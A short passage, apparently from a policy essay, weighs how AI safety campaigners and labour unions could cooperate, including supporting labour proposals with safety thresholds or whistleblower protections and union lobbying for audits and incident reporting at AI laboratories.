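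Safety campaigners also risk losing credibility by backing their partners' causes. If they had supported Colorado's truck bill, opponents could more easily dismiss their later warnings about loss of control over AI as special pleading. They could reduce this risk by supporting only labour proposals that include a safety threshold or protect workers who report problems. Unions, in turn, could lobby for audits and incident reporting at AI laboratories. Industry would find it hardest to dismiss unions' concern for safety there, because few of their members' jobs are at stake.
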